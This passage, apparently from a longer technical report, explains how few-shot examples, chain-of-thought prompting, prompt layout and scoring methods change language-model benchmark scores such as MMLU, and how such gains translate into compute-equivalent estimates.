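Later work showed that correct labels can matter more than this. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) found that how much they matter depends on the wording of the prompt and the size of the model. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) used examples that resembled the test question instead of random ones. Random labels then lowered scores significantly on almost all the datasets tested. This makes sense if a model tends to copy the label of a very similar example.

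Other researchers reversed the labels, so that "positive" always meant negative. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that this usually made LLaMa and Falcon, two families of open models, significantly worse, averaged over 100 runs. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) compared models of different sizes from several families, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Small models still answered according to the usual meaning of the labels, while large ones could follow the reversal. Large models could also learn arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar".

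These findings are compatible with those of Min and colleagues. A sufficiently large model can pick up the consistent rule in reversed labels, but random labels contain no such rule, so a model must rely mostly on what it learned about the task in pretraining. Many of the models that Min and colleagues tested were also weak. On many classification datasets, some did no better than chance even with correct labels, so wrong labels could hardly lower their scores.

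### Reading a zero-shot score

A zero-shot score depends both on whether the model can do the task and on whether the prompt makes the task and answer format clear. GPT-3's 14.4% on WebQuestions was a poor estimate of how many of the answers it knew, and the zeros on WiC are almost useless as a measure of ability. So a low zero-shot score is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill, especially if it is a base model.

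Solved examples matter for safety tests because anyone using the model can paste a few into the prompt. The risk is much the same in practice whether the examples teach the model a skill or bring out one it already had. A tester can find out which by trying examples with wrong labels. If these raise the score almost as much as correct examples do, the model probably had the skill already.

A low score with examples is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability than a low score without them, though it isn't proof. On WiC, GPT-3 scored 49.4 with 32 examples, and Brown and colleagues tried several other phrasings without strong results. They concluded that the model was weak at comparing two sentences. A different prompt or fine-tuning might still have helped.

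### Do examples still help?

Most people now use models fine-tuned to follow instructions. These models need examples less because they have already learned to answer in the requested form. *FewMMBench* (2026) tested six families of models that handle both images and text, using zero, four and eight examples. The instruction-tuned models gained little from the examples, while some base models improved by 10 points or more. Choosing relevant examples worked no better than choosing them at random.

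Examples can also lower scores. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) asked five instruction-tuned models to sort 200 news articles into four categories. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine precision and completeness on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | No examples | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
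| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

For Gemini and GPT-4o-mini, the improvements were too small to distinguish from chance. Llama 3.1 8B improved greatly with one solved example but lost nearly all of that gain with eight, and the largest Llama model did best with no examples.

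The test conditions may explain part of these falls. With fewer than four examples, the prompt leaves out at least one of the four categories, which may make the model favour the others. Dwivedi and Soni also cut off every reply after 20 tokens. When the prompt had five examples, their first program for reading the replies found no category in 76% of Llama 3.3's answers, which gave a score of 0.256. A revised program raised the score to 0.785. Their explanation of the error is doubtful, because the first program, as printed, should have found the category in the sample reply they quote. The results show that a prompt or a scoring program can easily change a score, but they are weaker evidence that examples make a model worse at sorting news.

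Examples can still help an instruction-tuned model with an unusual task. *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026) used Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to find statements in radiology reports about change since an earlier scan. Accuracy was 91.8% with no examples, 94.8% with three and 92.4% with five. On a second task, classifying how a disease had progressed, accuracy was about 96% with or without examples.

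The usual advice is to leave examples out of prompts for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek warns that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" its R1 model's performance. It recommends describing the problem directly and specifying the output format, but gives no figures to support this advice.

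*From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of solved examples on five smaller reasoning models. Each prompt included problems similar to the test question, retrieved from a collection of 114,000, with their full worked reasoning. On AIME 2025, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, one example lowered accuracy by 1% to 5%, and three lowered it by 4% to 8%. The models often copied steps from a problem that only looked similar. In one case, the example and the question both used the digits 1 to 8, and the model reused a way of splitting the digits that didn't suit the new problem.

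*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reports the opposite for a single example. On AIME 2024, most of the R1 models tested scored best or nearly best with one worked example, while further examples rarely helped and often hurt. The 32-billion-parameter version's score rose by 467% over a direct prompt. Its score without examples must therefore have been below 18%, whereas the full-size R1 scored 79.8% on the same test. The direct prompt probably suited the smaller model poorly, so much of the improvement may have come from fixing that prompt.

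Wang and colleagues also found a way to make examples useful. The model first compares the example with the new question and writes down which of the example's methods apply to the new question. It then solves the question using those notes, without seeing the example's worked solution. This raised the AIME 2025 score of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, from 34% to 48%. The method uses more compute than pasting in an example because the model writes several rounds of text for each question.

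## Chain-of-thought prompting from PaLM to reasoning models

Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 solved examples that showed only the answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google included the reasoning steps in each example, and their largest models became much better at problems that take several steps. They called the technique chain-of-thought prompting. Asking for the reasoning now helps less than it did, because many models write it out anyway.

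### Why written steps help

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence. The model is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer below, and it produces a token in one pass through the stack. If the second step of a calculation needs the result of the first, it has to happen in a higher layer, so a long enough calculation needs more layers than the model has.

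Writing out intermediate results lets a model do more computation in sequence than its layers alone allow, because the bottom layer can take each written result as input at the next token and continue from there. A model with 100 layers that writes 50 tokens before its answer can perform up to about 5,000 layers of computation in sequence instead of 100. Enlarging the model is a poor substitute, because the number of parameters grows roughly with the number of layers times the square of their width. If depth and width grow in proportion, a model with nine times the parameters has only about twice as many layers.

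If this explanation is right, extra tokens should help only when they carry intermediate results. Wei and colleagues tested this with LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter Google model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model scored 6.5% when the examples in its prompt gave only the answers, and 14.3% when they also showed the working. When the examples led it to write dots before the answer in place of the working, it scored 6.4%. When the working came after the answer, too late to affect it, the score was 6.1%. Writing only an equation before the answer didn't help on GSM8K either (5.4%), although it did on easier problems, where the equation follows directly from the question.

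*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) ran a similar test on a 175-billion-parameter model from Anthropic. With dots in place of its reasoning, the model did no better on any of eight benchmarks than when it answered immediately. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged. In the models of that period, then, the benefit came from the content of the steps, not from the extra tokens or the exact wording.

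### Worked examples in the prompt

Wei and colleagues wrote out solutions to eight word problems by hand and put these same eight examples before every question on four of their five arithmetic benchmarks. The comparison prompt showed each example problem with only its answer. The team tested five model families without fine-tuning, including PaLM, a Google model with versions of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

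On GSM8K, chain-of-thought prompting raised the largest PaLM's score from 17.9% to 56.9%, slightly above the 55% scored by a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a trained verifier. The smallest PaLM's score fell from 4.9% to 4.1%. Similarly, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 rose from 15.6% to 46.9%, while the 6.7-billion version fell from 4.0% to 2.4%. The small models wrote fluent steps that didn't make sense and led to wrong answers.

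The benefit also depended on how many steps a problem needed. The largest PaLM model scored 94.1% on single-operation problems with or without chain-of-thought prompting. On MultiArith, whose problems take several operations, chain-of-thought prompting raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%.

Any reasonable style of chain of thought helped on arithmetic, but some tasks were more sensitive to how the examples were written. One task asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people have either flipped it or left it alone. LaMDA scored 99.6% with one author's examples and 71.4% with another's, compared with about 50% without a chain of thought. In a preliminary experiment, two authors couldn't write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that let the model do it perfectly. A tester with only the first two prompts would have concluded that the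 model lacked the skill.

### "Let's think step by step"

Worked examples both get the model to write steps and show it which steps to write. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples. They put the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model continue. They then gave the model its own reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the answer from what it wrote next.

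Their main model was a version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned from GPT-3 to follow instructions. These are its GSM8K scores:

| Prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 10.4 |
| Eight examples, answers only | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 40.7 |
| Eight examples with working | 48.7 |
| Both | 51.5 |

The sentence raised the score by 30 points, and replacing it with eight worked examples added only 8 more. So most of the gain came from getting the model to write steps at all. The model must already have been able to produce roughly the right steps. The sentence similarly raised PaLM 540B's score from 12.5% to 43.0%.

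Some of the other gains that Kojima and colleagues reported depended on how they extracted the answer. On StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water, the sentence seemed to raise the score from 12.7% to 54.8%. But guessing would score about 50%, so the lower score was due to a bad prompt. When they ended both prompts with the simpler phrase "The answer is", the scores were 54.3% without reasoning and 52.3% with it. The same change raised the coin-flip baseline from 12.8% to 53.8%, but reasoning still added 34 points. The GSM8K result hardly changed. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, reasoning lowered the score with either phrase.

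### Two estimates of the gain

Davidson and colleagues calculated the compute-equivalent gain from the PaLM results. All three PaLM models trained on 780 billion tokens, so their training compute is proportional to their size. On GSM8K, the 62-billion model scored 29.9% with the working, which beat the 540-billion model's 17.9% without it. The gain is therefore at least

540 / 62 ≈ 9.

Another task was to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". The 8-billion-parameter model scored about 18% with working, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored 7.6% without it. That makes the gain at least 540/8, or about 67. But the worked examples for this task spelled out the whole method, so the model only had to repeat it with new letters. The gain is also inflated because scores without working rose little with model size, from 2.6% to 6.8% to 7.6%.

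The GSM8K figure is a lower bound, and the true gain may be much higher. Without chain-of-thought prompting, the score rose by 8.3 points between the 62-billion and 540-billion-parameter models, or about 8.8 points per tenfold increase in compute. If that trend continued in a straight line, the 62-billion model would need about 200 times its compute to match its own score with chain-of-thought prompting, and the 540-billion model would need about 26,000 times. These estimates are unreliable and probably too high, because scores near the bottom of an S-shaped curve rise slowly at first and faster later.

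Davidson and colleagues based their estimate of inference compute on the worked solutions in the prompts, which were up to 10 times as long as the answers. At that length, the 62-billion-parameter model uses slightly more compute to write its response than the 540-billion-parameter model uses to write a bare answer. The prompt replaces training compute but doesn't reduce the compute needed for each answer.

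Gains on PaLM's other benchmarks vary widely. In the table below, the gain is at least 9 where the 62-billion-parameter model with chain-of-thought prompting beat the 540-billion-parameter model without it. The other figures are rough because they are linear interpolations between the two models' scores without chain-of-thought prompting.

| Benchmark | 62B, answers only | 62B, with working | 540B, answers only | Gain |
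|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 9.6 | 29.9 | 17.9 | > 9 |
| MAWPS (arithmetic problems) | 61.8 | 80.3 | 79.2 | > 9 |
| Plausibility of sentences about sport | 72.1 | 93.6 | 80.5 | > 9 |
| Working out dates | 29.8 | 44.7 | 49.0 | ~5 |
| StrategyQA | 58.4 | 63.4 | 68.6 | ~3 |
| ASDiv (arithmetic problems) | 58.7 | 61.9 | 72.1 | ~1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 65.4 | 68.1 | 78.1 | ~1.6 |
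| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 48.2 | 46.7 | 69.4 | ~0.9 |

Davidson and colleagues worried that PaLM was a poor baseline, so they made a second estimate from the models of Lanham and colleagues. They drew a line between the scores of a 52-billion- and a 175-billion-parameter model without chain of thought, and found the model size at which the line reached the 52-billion model's score with chain of thought. On seven of the eight benchmarks, the gain was only 1.2 to 2. These seven were mostly multiple-choice questions on science, general knowledge and logic, and included MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, where the gain was 1.2.

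On the eighth benchmark, a set of algebra problems called AQuA, chain of thought raised the 175-billion-parameter model's score from 28% to 43%, by far the largest improvement on any of the eight. Yet the calculated gain was 0.05, which would make chain of thought as bad as shrinking the model by a factor of 20. That figure is meaningless, because without chain of thought the 175-billion model happened to score lower than the 52-billion one. The line relating score to model size therefore slopes downwards, and a higher score corresponds to a smaller model.

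So the range of 1.2 to 2 leaves out the one benchmark that resembles GSM8K, and the two estimates mostly measure different tasks. PaLM's results support this reading. Its gain on CommonsenseQA was about 1.6, well within the second estimate's range, even though the baseline was the same as for GSM8K.

The quality of the baseline probably matters too. Like the largest GPT-3, the largest PaLM had little training data for its size, only 1.4 tokens per parameter compared with about 13 for the 62-billion-parameter version. A model with the same compute but a better balance of parameters and data would probably have reduced the gap. It would have had to score 12 points higher on GSM8K to invalidate the bound of 9, so that bound may well hold.

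The second estimate also has weaknesses. Lanham and colleagues don't describe how their models were pre-trained, so Davidson and colleagues inferred from the paper's date that the models were less undertrained than PaLM. They also assumed that both sizes trained on the same number of tokens. If the data had grown in proportion to model size, the compute ratios would be the squares of the size ratios, and the gains would be about 1.4 to 4. The highest figure, 2, is also doubtful because it comes from HellaSwag, where models choose the most sensible continuation of a text. Chain of thought lowered the 175-billion-parameter model's score on it by 4.7 points.

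### Which tasks benefit

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched the papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in total. Chain of thought improved scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose from 56.1 to 56.8.

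Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave a similar result. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, while performance on commonsense and reading questions improved little or not at all. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. The equals sign is an imperfect marker of question type, since it may appear because the model used a calculation, but it separates mathematical questions from others well.

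Sprague and colleagues then separated planning from execution on mathematical problems. The model first wrote a plan as a Python program. It then either answered immediately, worked through the program in writing, or had a Python interpreter run it. On many of the datasets, the plan alone accounted for little of the gain. Working through it in writing helped much more, and using the interpreter usually gave the best results. Chain of thought therefore seems to help mainly by keeping track of intermediate results, as the argument about layers would predict. A calculator or solver does that more reliably where one is available.

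Chain-of-thought reasoning has less effect on the answer when a question needs few dependent steps. Lanham and colleagues compared the answers a model gave without any reasoning to those it gave after the full chain. The chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions and more than 60% of the time on AQuA.

Chain-of-thought prompting still helps most on math. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports average gains across three models of about 61 points on both GSM8K and MATH, 3 on MMLU and 1 on ARC, a set of science questions. The average gain on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, was also about 1 point, but results varied widely by model, at −29, +9 and +23 points.

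One of the three, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, went from 23.1% to 91.1% on GSM8K. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting gave clear gains only in models with around 100 billion parameters. Developers have since taught much smaller models to reason in writing, so the size at which chain of thought starts to help depends on how a model is trained.

### How the gain moved into the model

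A developer can fine-tune a model on worked solutions so that it writes them without a special prompt. Researchers were doing this by 2022, using reasoning that the model itself had written. By 2024, as Sprague and colleagues note, ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 3.1 reasoned in writing by default when given a suitable problem. Reasoning training later made the chains of thought much longer. The model's ordinary score now includes the improvement from written steps, and its ordinary inference compute includes the compute used to write them.

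When models reason without being asked, an experiment on the prompt measures something different. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing stopped the model from reasoning when it was supposed to answer directly. They tested 36 models with two versions of the direct answer. In the "requested" version, they asked for the final answer without any working. In the "forced" version, they wrote the opening of the answer for the model and stopped it after 16 more tokens.

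Many models did not comply when asked to answer directly. Across 29 open models, 43% of the GSM8K answers given under this instruction were longer than 16 tokens, and most of those long answers contained reasoning. Even when one version of the prompt told the models not to show any working under any circumstances, a third of their answers were long. With no instruction about whether to show working, nearly every answer was long.

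The most accurate model was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, which Ariel and colleagues ran with its reasoning mode off. On the 398 problems with numerical answers in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, asking it to think step by step raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over the requested answers and 16.0 points over the forced ones. If tenfold training compute added 10 points on this test, those improvements would be equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 2 and 40. The gain from tenfold compute would also depend on the baseline, so the example only shows how much the choice of baseline can change the estimate.

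Both figures are correct. The 2.7-point gain comes from adding the instruction to a prompt that asks for the answer alone. The 16.0-point gain is closer to what written reasoning contributes. The 29 open models sometimes wrote long responses even when asked for only the answer. On those MATH-500 questions, they were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% with forced answers and 46.9% with chain of thought. Their unrequested reasoning therefore accounted for about 70% of the improvement from forced answers to chain of thought.

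That reasoning also uses tokens. For one MATH-500 problem, a Qwen3 model's forced answer took 12 tokens, its requested answer 84 and its chain of thought 218. The chain of thought was therefore 2.6 times as long as the requested answer and 18 times as long as the forced answer. A contaminated baseline thus understates both the benefit of reasoning and the number of tokens it adds.

Switching from one baseline to the other also reversed which of two models gained more in about a fifth of pairs. Wei and colleagues' finding that larger models gain more depends on the baseline too. On MATH-500, it held in seven of eight model series with requested answers but in only four with forced ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks, it held in six series with requested answers and in all eight with forced ones.

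The same problem may explain some of the cases in which solved examples lower a score. On GSM8K, five examples with bare answers reduced accuracy by 5.7 points when the models could write as much as they liked, but raised it by 2.9 points when length was limited. The examples made the task slightly clearer, but they also cut the share of long answers from 44% to 4%, which stopped the models from working through the problems.

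The flagship models of three leading developers no longer allow users to switch reasoning off, so evaluators who want a direct answer have to force one. Safety tests aim to find the best a model can do, so they should leave reasoning on. A model that reasons by default already has most of the gain from chain of thought, so a forecaster who multiplies its training compute by a further factor of 9 would count the same improvement twice.

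### What models can solve without writing

The measured gain from written reasoning could also shrink if models get better at solving problems in a single pass. Evidence so far indicates that they are getting better at this, but are improving faster at reasoning in writing.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) replaced the chains of thought of four open reasoning models with meaningless filler and made the models answer immediately. This lowered their accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points, so they could solve at most 48% of the problems without the chain. Larger models solved more problems without it, but the loss stayed roughly the same. The loss could be greater on harder problems, and Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on AIME 2024. As models improve, the loss on a fixed benchmark can't stay constant indefinitely, because once a model scores close to 100% with its full chain, any further improvement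 without the chain must reduce the difference.

Measuring the length of tasks avoids that ceiling. A model's time horizon is the time a person typically needs for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that, without written reasoning, the horizon doubles every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject. An earlier study of software tasks, in which models could reason in writing and act as agents, found a doubling time of 182 days. At those rates, the horizon multiplies by about 1.9 to 2.8 each year without written reasoning and by 4 with it.

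Redwood Research concludes that most capability gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning. The two trends come from different kinds of task, and the software agents also had tools, so the difference can't be attributed to reasoning alone. But if the conclusion is even roughly right, written reasoning has become more valuable even as prompting models for it has become less useful.

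## One model, several scores on MMLU

A tester can change a model's score by several points without changing the model or the questions. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a good example because nearly every developer has published a score on it. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released the test in 2020, with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

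### What the tester has to choose

The tester decides how many solved questions to put in the prompt, usually five from the same subject, and whether the model may reason in writing before it answers.

The next choice is how to read the answer. Suppose the correct answer is B, and after "Answer:" a model gives a probability of 40% to "The", 25% to "B", 15% to "A" and less to everything else. A program that compares only the probabilities of the four letters marks this as correct, while one that checks the text the model would write finds "The" and marks it as wrong.

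A program can also compare the probabilities of the full answers, including both the letter and the text after it. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. If every token had a probability of 50%, an answer of five tokens would get about 3% and one of ten tokens about 0.1%. Testers can correct for length by dividing the logarithm of the product by the number of tokens, but they don't always.

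The layout also varies. The options may be labeled with letters or numbers, and the solved questions may be separated by a blank line or another separator. Models fine-tuned for conversation are designed to take prompts in a chat template, a set of markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A tester can leave the template out, put the whole prompt into one user turn, or present each solved question as an earlier exchange.

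### Three programs for the same test

In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a public leaderboard on which Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower on MMLU than in the paper that introduced them. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the testing software. Meta had adapted the original program by MMLU's creators, which compares the probabilities a model gives to the four answer letters. The leaderboard used the Harness, a program from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, which compared the probabilities of the full answers. A third program, from Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), checks which letter the model writes. All three programs put five solved questions in the prompt.

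Hugging Face ran eight models through all three programs. The table gives the scores in percent, with each model's rank in brackets.

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 (1) | 63.7 (1) | 48.8 (2) |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 (2) | 58.3 (2) | 45.7 (3) |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 (3) | 57.1 (3) | 52.7 (1) |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0 (4) | 47.1 (4) | 37.7 (4) |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 (5) | 33.9 (5) | 34.2 (6) |
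| RedPajama 7B | 26.9 (6) | 27.5 (7) | 34.0 (7) |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 (7) | 25.6 (8) | 33.3 (8) |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 (8) | 27.8 (6) | 35.0 (5) |

The original program and HELM give nearly the same scores. With the Harness, LLaMA 65B scored 15 points lower and lost first place, while Falcon 7B scored almost 10 points higher and rose from last to fifth. The three weakest models scored close to chance when they had to pick a letter. They had probably not learned to connect the letters with the answers, but could sometimes assign a higher probability to the text of the right answer than to the others. For these models, the Harness may have been the better test of knowledge. The scoring method may not explain the whole difference, because the Harness prompt also left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices".

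Anyone who had retrained LLaMA 65B perfectly and tested it with the Harness would have compared the result with the published score and concluded that the training had failed. Volunteers later changed the Harness to match the original program.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

Google announced its Gemini models in December 2023. *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) reported that the largest, Gemini Ultra, scored 90.0% on MMLU and was the first model to outperform human experts, who scored 89.8%. Google's product page listed the 90.0% beside 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4, with a footnote explaining that the prompting techniques differed.

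GPT-4 had answered each question once, after five solved examples. Gemini Ultra had written 32 chains of thought for each question. If enough of them agreed, the system submitted their answer. Otherwise it submitted the answer that the model gave without any reasoning. Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gives scores for both models with both methods:

| Model | Five examples, one answer | 32 chains of thought with the fallback |
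|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 83.7 | 90.04 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4 | 87.29 |

Gemini Ultra led GPT-4 by 2.7 points with the new method and trailed it by 2.7 points with the usual one. The announcement compared Ultra's better score with GPT-4's worse one, which gave a lead of 3.6 points. Ultra also beat the human experts only with the new method. The 90% score was real, but it required generating about 33 answers to each question, and much of the published lead came from the difference in method.

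In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang (2024) criticised this comparison and tested 25 models themselves, giving each one the same five examples per subject and nearly the same prompt. The scores they measured differed from the developers' by up to 5 points. GPT-4 scored 82.4% instead of 86.4%, and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 scored 73.5% instead of 78.5%. Claude 2.1 was one point ahead of the open model Qwen1.5 72B in the developers' figures but four points behind it in these tests.

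All eight closed models scored lower than their developers had reported, while 13 of the 17 open models scored higher. Developers of closed models may have used prompts that suited their models, or the standard prompt may have worked poorly for those models. Some developers had also tested internal versions that outsiders couldn't use.

Mai and Liang couldn't use exactly the same prompt for every model. Anthropic's interface rejected the standard format for Claude 2, and Claude 3 replied in full sentences until they told it to answer with a single letter.

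### Punctuation, spacing and labels

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) was the first large study of prompt layout alone. It varied only details such as capital letters, separators, spaces and option numbering across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, keeping the instructions and solved examples the same. With ten random formats per task, the median difference between the best and worst was 7.5 points. On one task, LLaMA-2 13B's score varied by 76 points.

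Changing the format could also reverse which model scored higher. When one of the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2 led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a second format about 14% of the time. How well a format worked for one model only weakly predicted how well it worked for another.

Later models can be just as sensitive. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 different characters as the separator between solved examples and changed nothing else. MMLU scores varied by 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 24 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B, and any of the three could rank first depending on the character. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" between the examples and 33.0% with "?".

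These extremes overstate the risk in an ordinary test. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over the 30 characters with a standard deviation of 8.8, so the question mark was an outlier. Su and colleagues also put all the examples into a single user turn and did not try to get the best score from any model. A line break, which most testers would use, was among the best separators. Qwen's score rose by 14.2 points when the prompt specified the separator, so the model had probably had trouble identifying where one example ended and the next began.

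Some of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring method. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates that varied the wording and the option labels. They scored the replies with the usual automatic methods, and also by asking another language model whether each reply matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when they scored it by comparing the probabilities of the options. The standard deviation was 28 points with that method and 0.5 points when the other language model judged the replies.

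The models' rankings also varied less between templates. Hua and colleagues measured this with a correlation that equals 1 when every template ranks the models in the same order and is near 0 when the orders are unrelated. For the same four open models, the correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA. On MATH, a carefully written program that recognises equivalent expressions did as well as the judge.

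Human markers read the replies to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks and confirmed that the judge was reliable. In their marking, a model was still right with some templates and wrong with others on 27% of the questions overall and 48% of those from GPQA. Many of these changes cancel out in the average, which can make a model look steadier than it is on individual questions.

### Tuning the prompt for each model

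If one layout suits some models better than others, a fixed prompt will understate what some of them can do. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, measured this effect by testing six models on seven HELM benchmarks with five prompting methods. The first was HELM's usual prompt, which has no examples and doesn't ask for reasoning. The second kept HELM's instruction but used the layout of DSPy, a programming framework for prompts. The third added a request to reason step by step. The last two also searched automatically for good solved examples, and one of them rewrote the instruction as well.

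Averaged over all benchmarks, the models scored 60.5% with HELM's usual prompt, 61.4% with the new layout, 66.2% with reasoning and 66.3% with the automatic searches. HELM's prompt therefore understated the models' scores by about 6 points, mostly because it lacked an instruction to reason. With reasoning, further tuning of the prompt made almost no difference on average.

One of the seven benchmarks was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that the original test had become too easy, with models reaching the human baseline. These are the MMLU-Pro scores:

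| Model | HELM's prompt | New layout | New layout and reasoning | Best of the five methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 77.1 | 78.4 | 76.2 | 78.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 | 77.7 | 79.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.1 | 70.3 | 75.3 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.7 | 62.7 | 68.5 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4o | 62.2 | 60.7 | 67.6 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 44.9 | 41.7 | 66.2 | 68.6 |

With the best method for each model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet overtook o3 Mini, and the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because each MMLU-Pro score has a margin of error of about 3 points. Taking the highest of five scores also favours models whose scores vary a lot. But the change for Qwen3 4B is much too large to be noise. It trailed a model with about 18 times as many parameters by 20 points on HELM's prompt and matched it on the best prompt.

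Automatic tuning can also lower scores. Rewriting the instruction and choosing examples for Llama 3.3 reduced its score to 56.5%, 8 points below its score with HELM's prompt. The search had only 70 MMLU-Pro questions to use. Even the most expensive search cost less than $10, but the examples it chose added about 1,800 tokens to every question, compared with 164 for the new layout with a request to reason. o3 Mini, the only model in the study with reasoning training, gained the least from these prompting changes.

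Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) found larger changes in rank in *Optimization before Evaluation*. They tuned prompts for five anonymized models from 2024 by having GPT-4o propose new instructions and keeping those that scored better on validation questions. On MMLU, Model C scored highest with the standard prompt, but Model B scored highest after tuning, and three of the ten pairs of models changed order. Only one pair changed order when tuning also selected solved examples for the prompt. Across eight datasets, tuning the instructions alone left only about six in ten pairs in the same order.

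Some of this must also be due to chance, since Sadjoli and colleagues ran each search only once. On OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, all five models scored between 94.8% and 97.2% after tuning, so their ranking on it means little.

### From points to training compute

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) fitted a scaling curve to the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models. It converted each score s to log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), because this turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line. Among models from the same developer and period, ten times as much training compute added 0.79 to the log-odds.

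The new layout raised Gemini 2.0 Flash from 66.1% to 70.3%, with the same instruction, no examples and no request to reason. The log-odds are 0.668 for the first score and 0.862 for the second, a difference of 0.194. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore

10^(0.194/0.79) ≈ 1.8.

Correcting both scores for guessing also gives 1.8. But the same change of layout lowered GPT-4o's score by 1.5 points and Qwen3 4B's by 3.2, which gives "gains" of about 0.8 and 0.7. Across the six models, the layout was no better in general. Three scores rose, three fell, and the average moved only from 65.2% to 65.3%. A forecaster who saw only the Gemini figures might wrongly conclude that someone had found a way to get 1.8 times as much out of the same training compute.

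The error is large enough to distort a trend. Mertens and colleagues estimate that improvements in methods shared by all developers multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between the start of their data (late 2022 and 2023) and the end (late 2024 and early 2025). A factor of 1.8 is nearly 30% of that on a logarithmic scale. The error distorts comparisons between two models more. Gemini 2.0 Flash's lead over GPT-4o was equivalent to 1.6 times the training compute with HELM's prompt and 3.5 times with the new layout.

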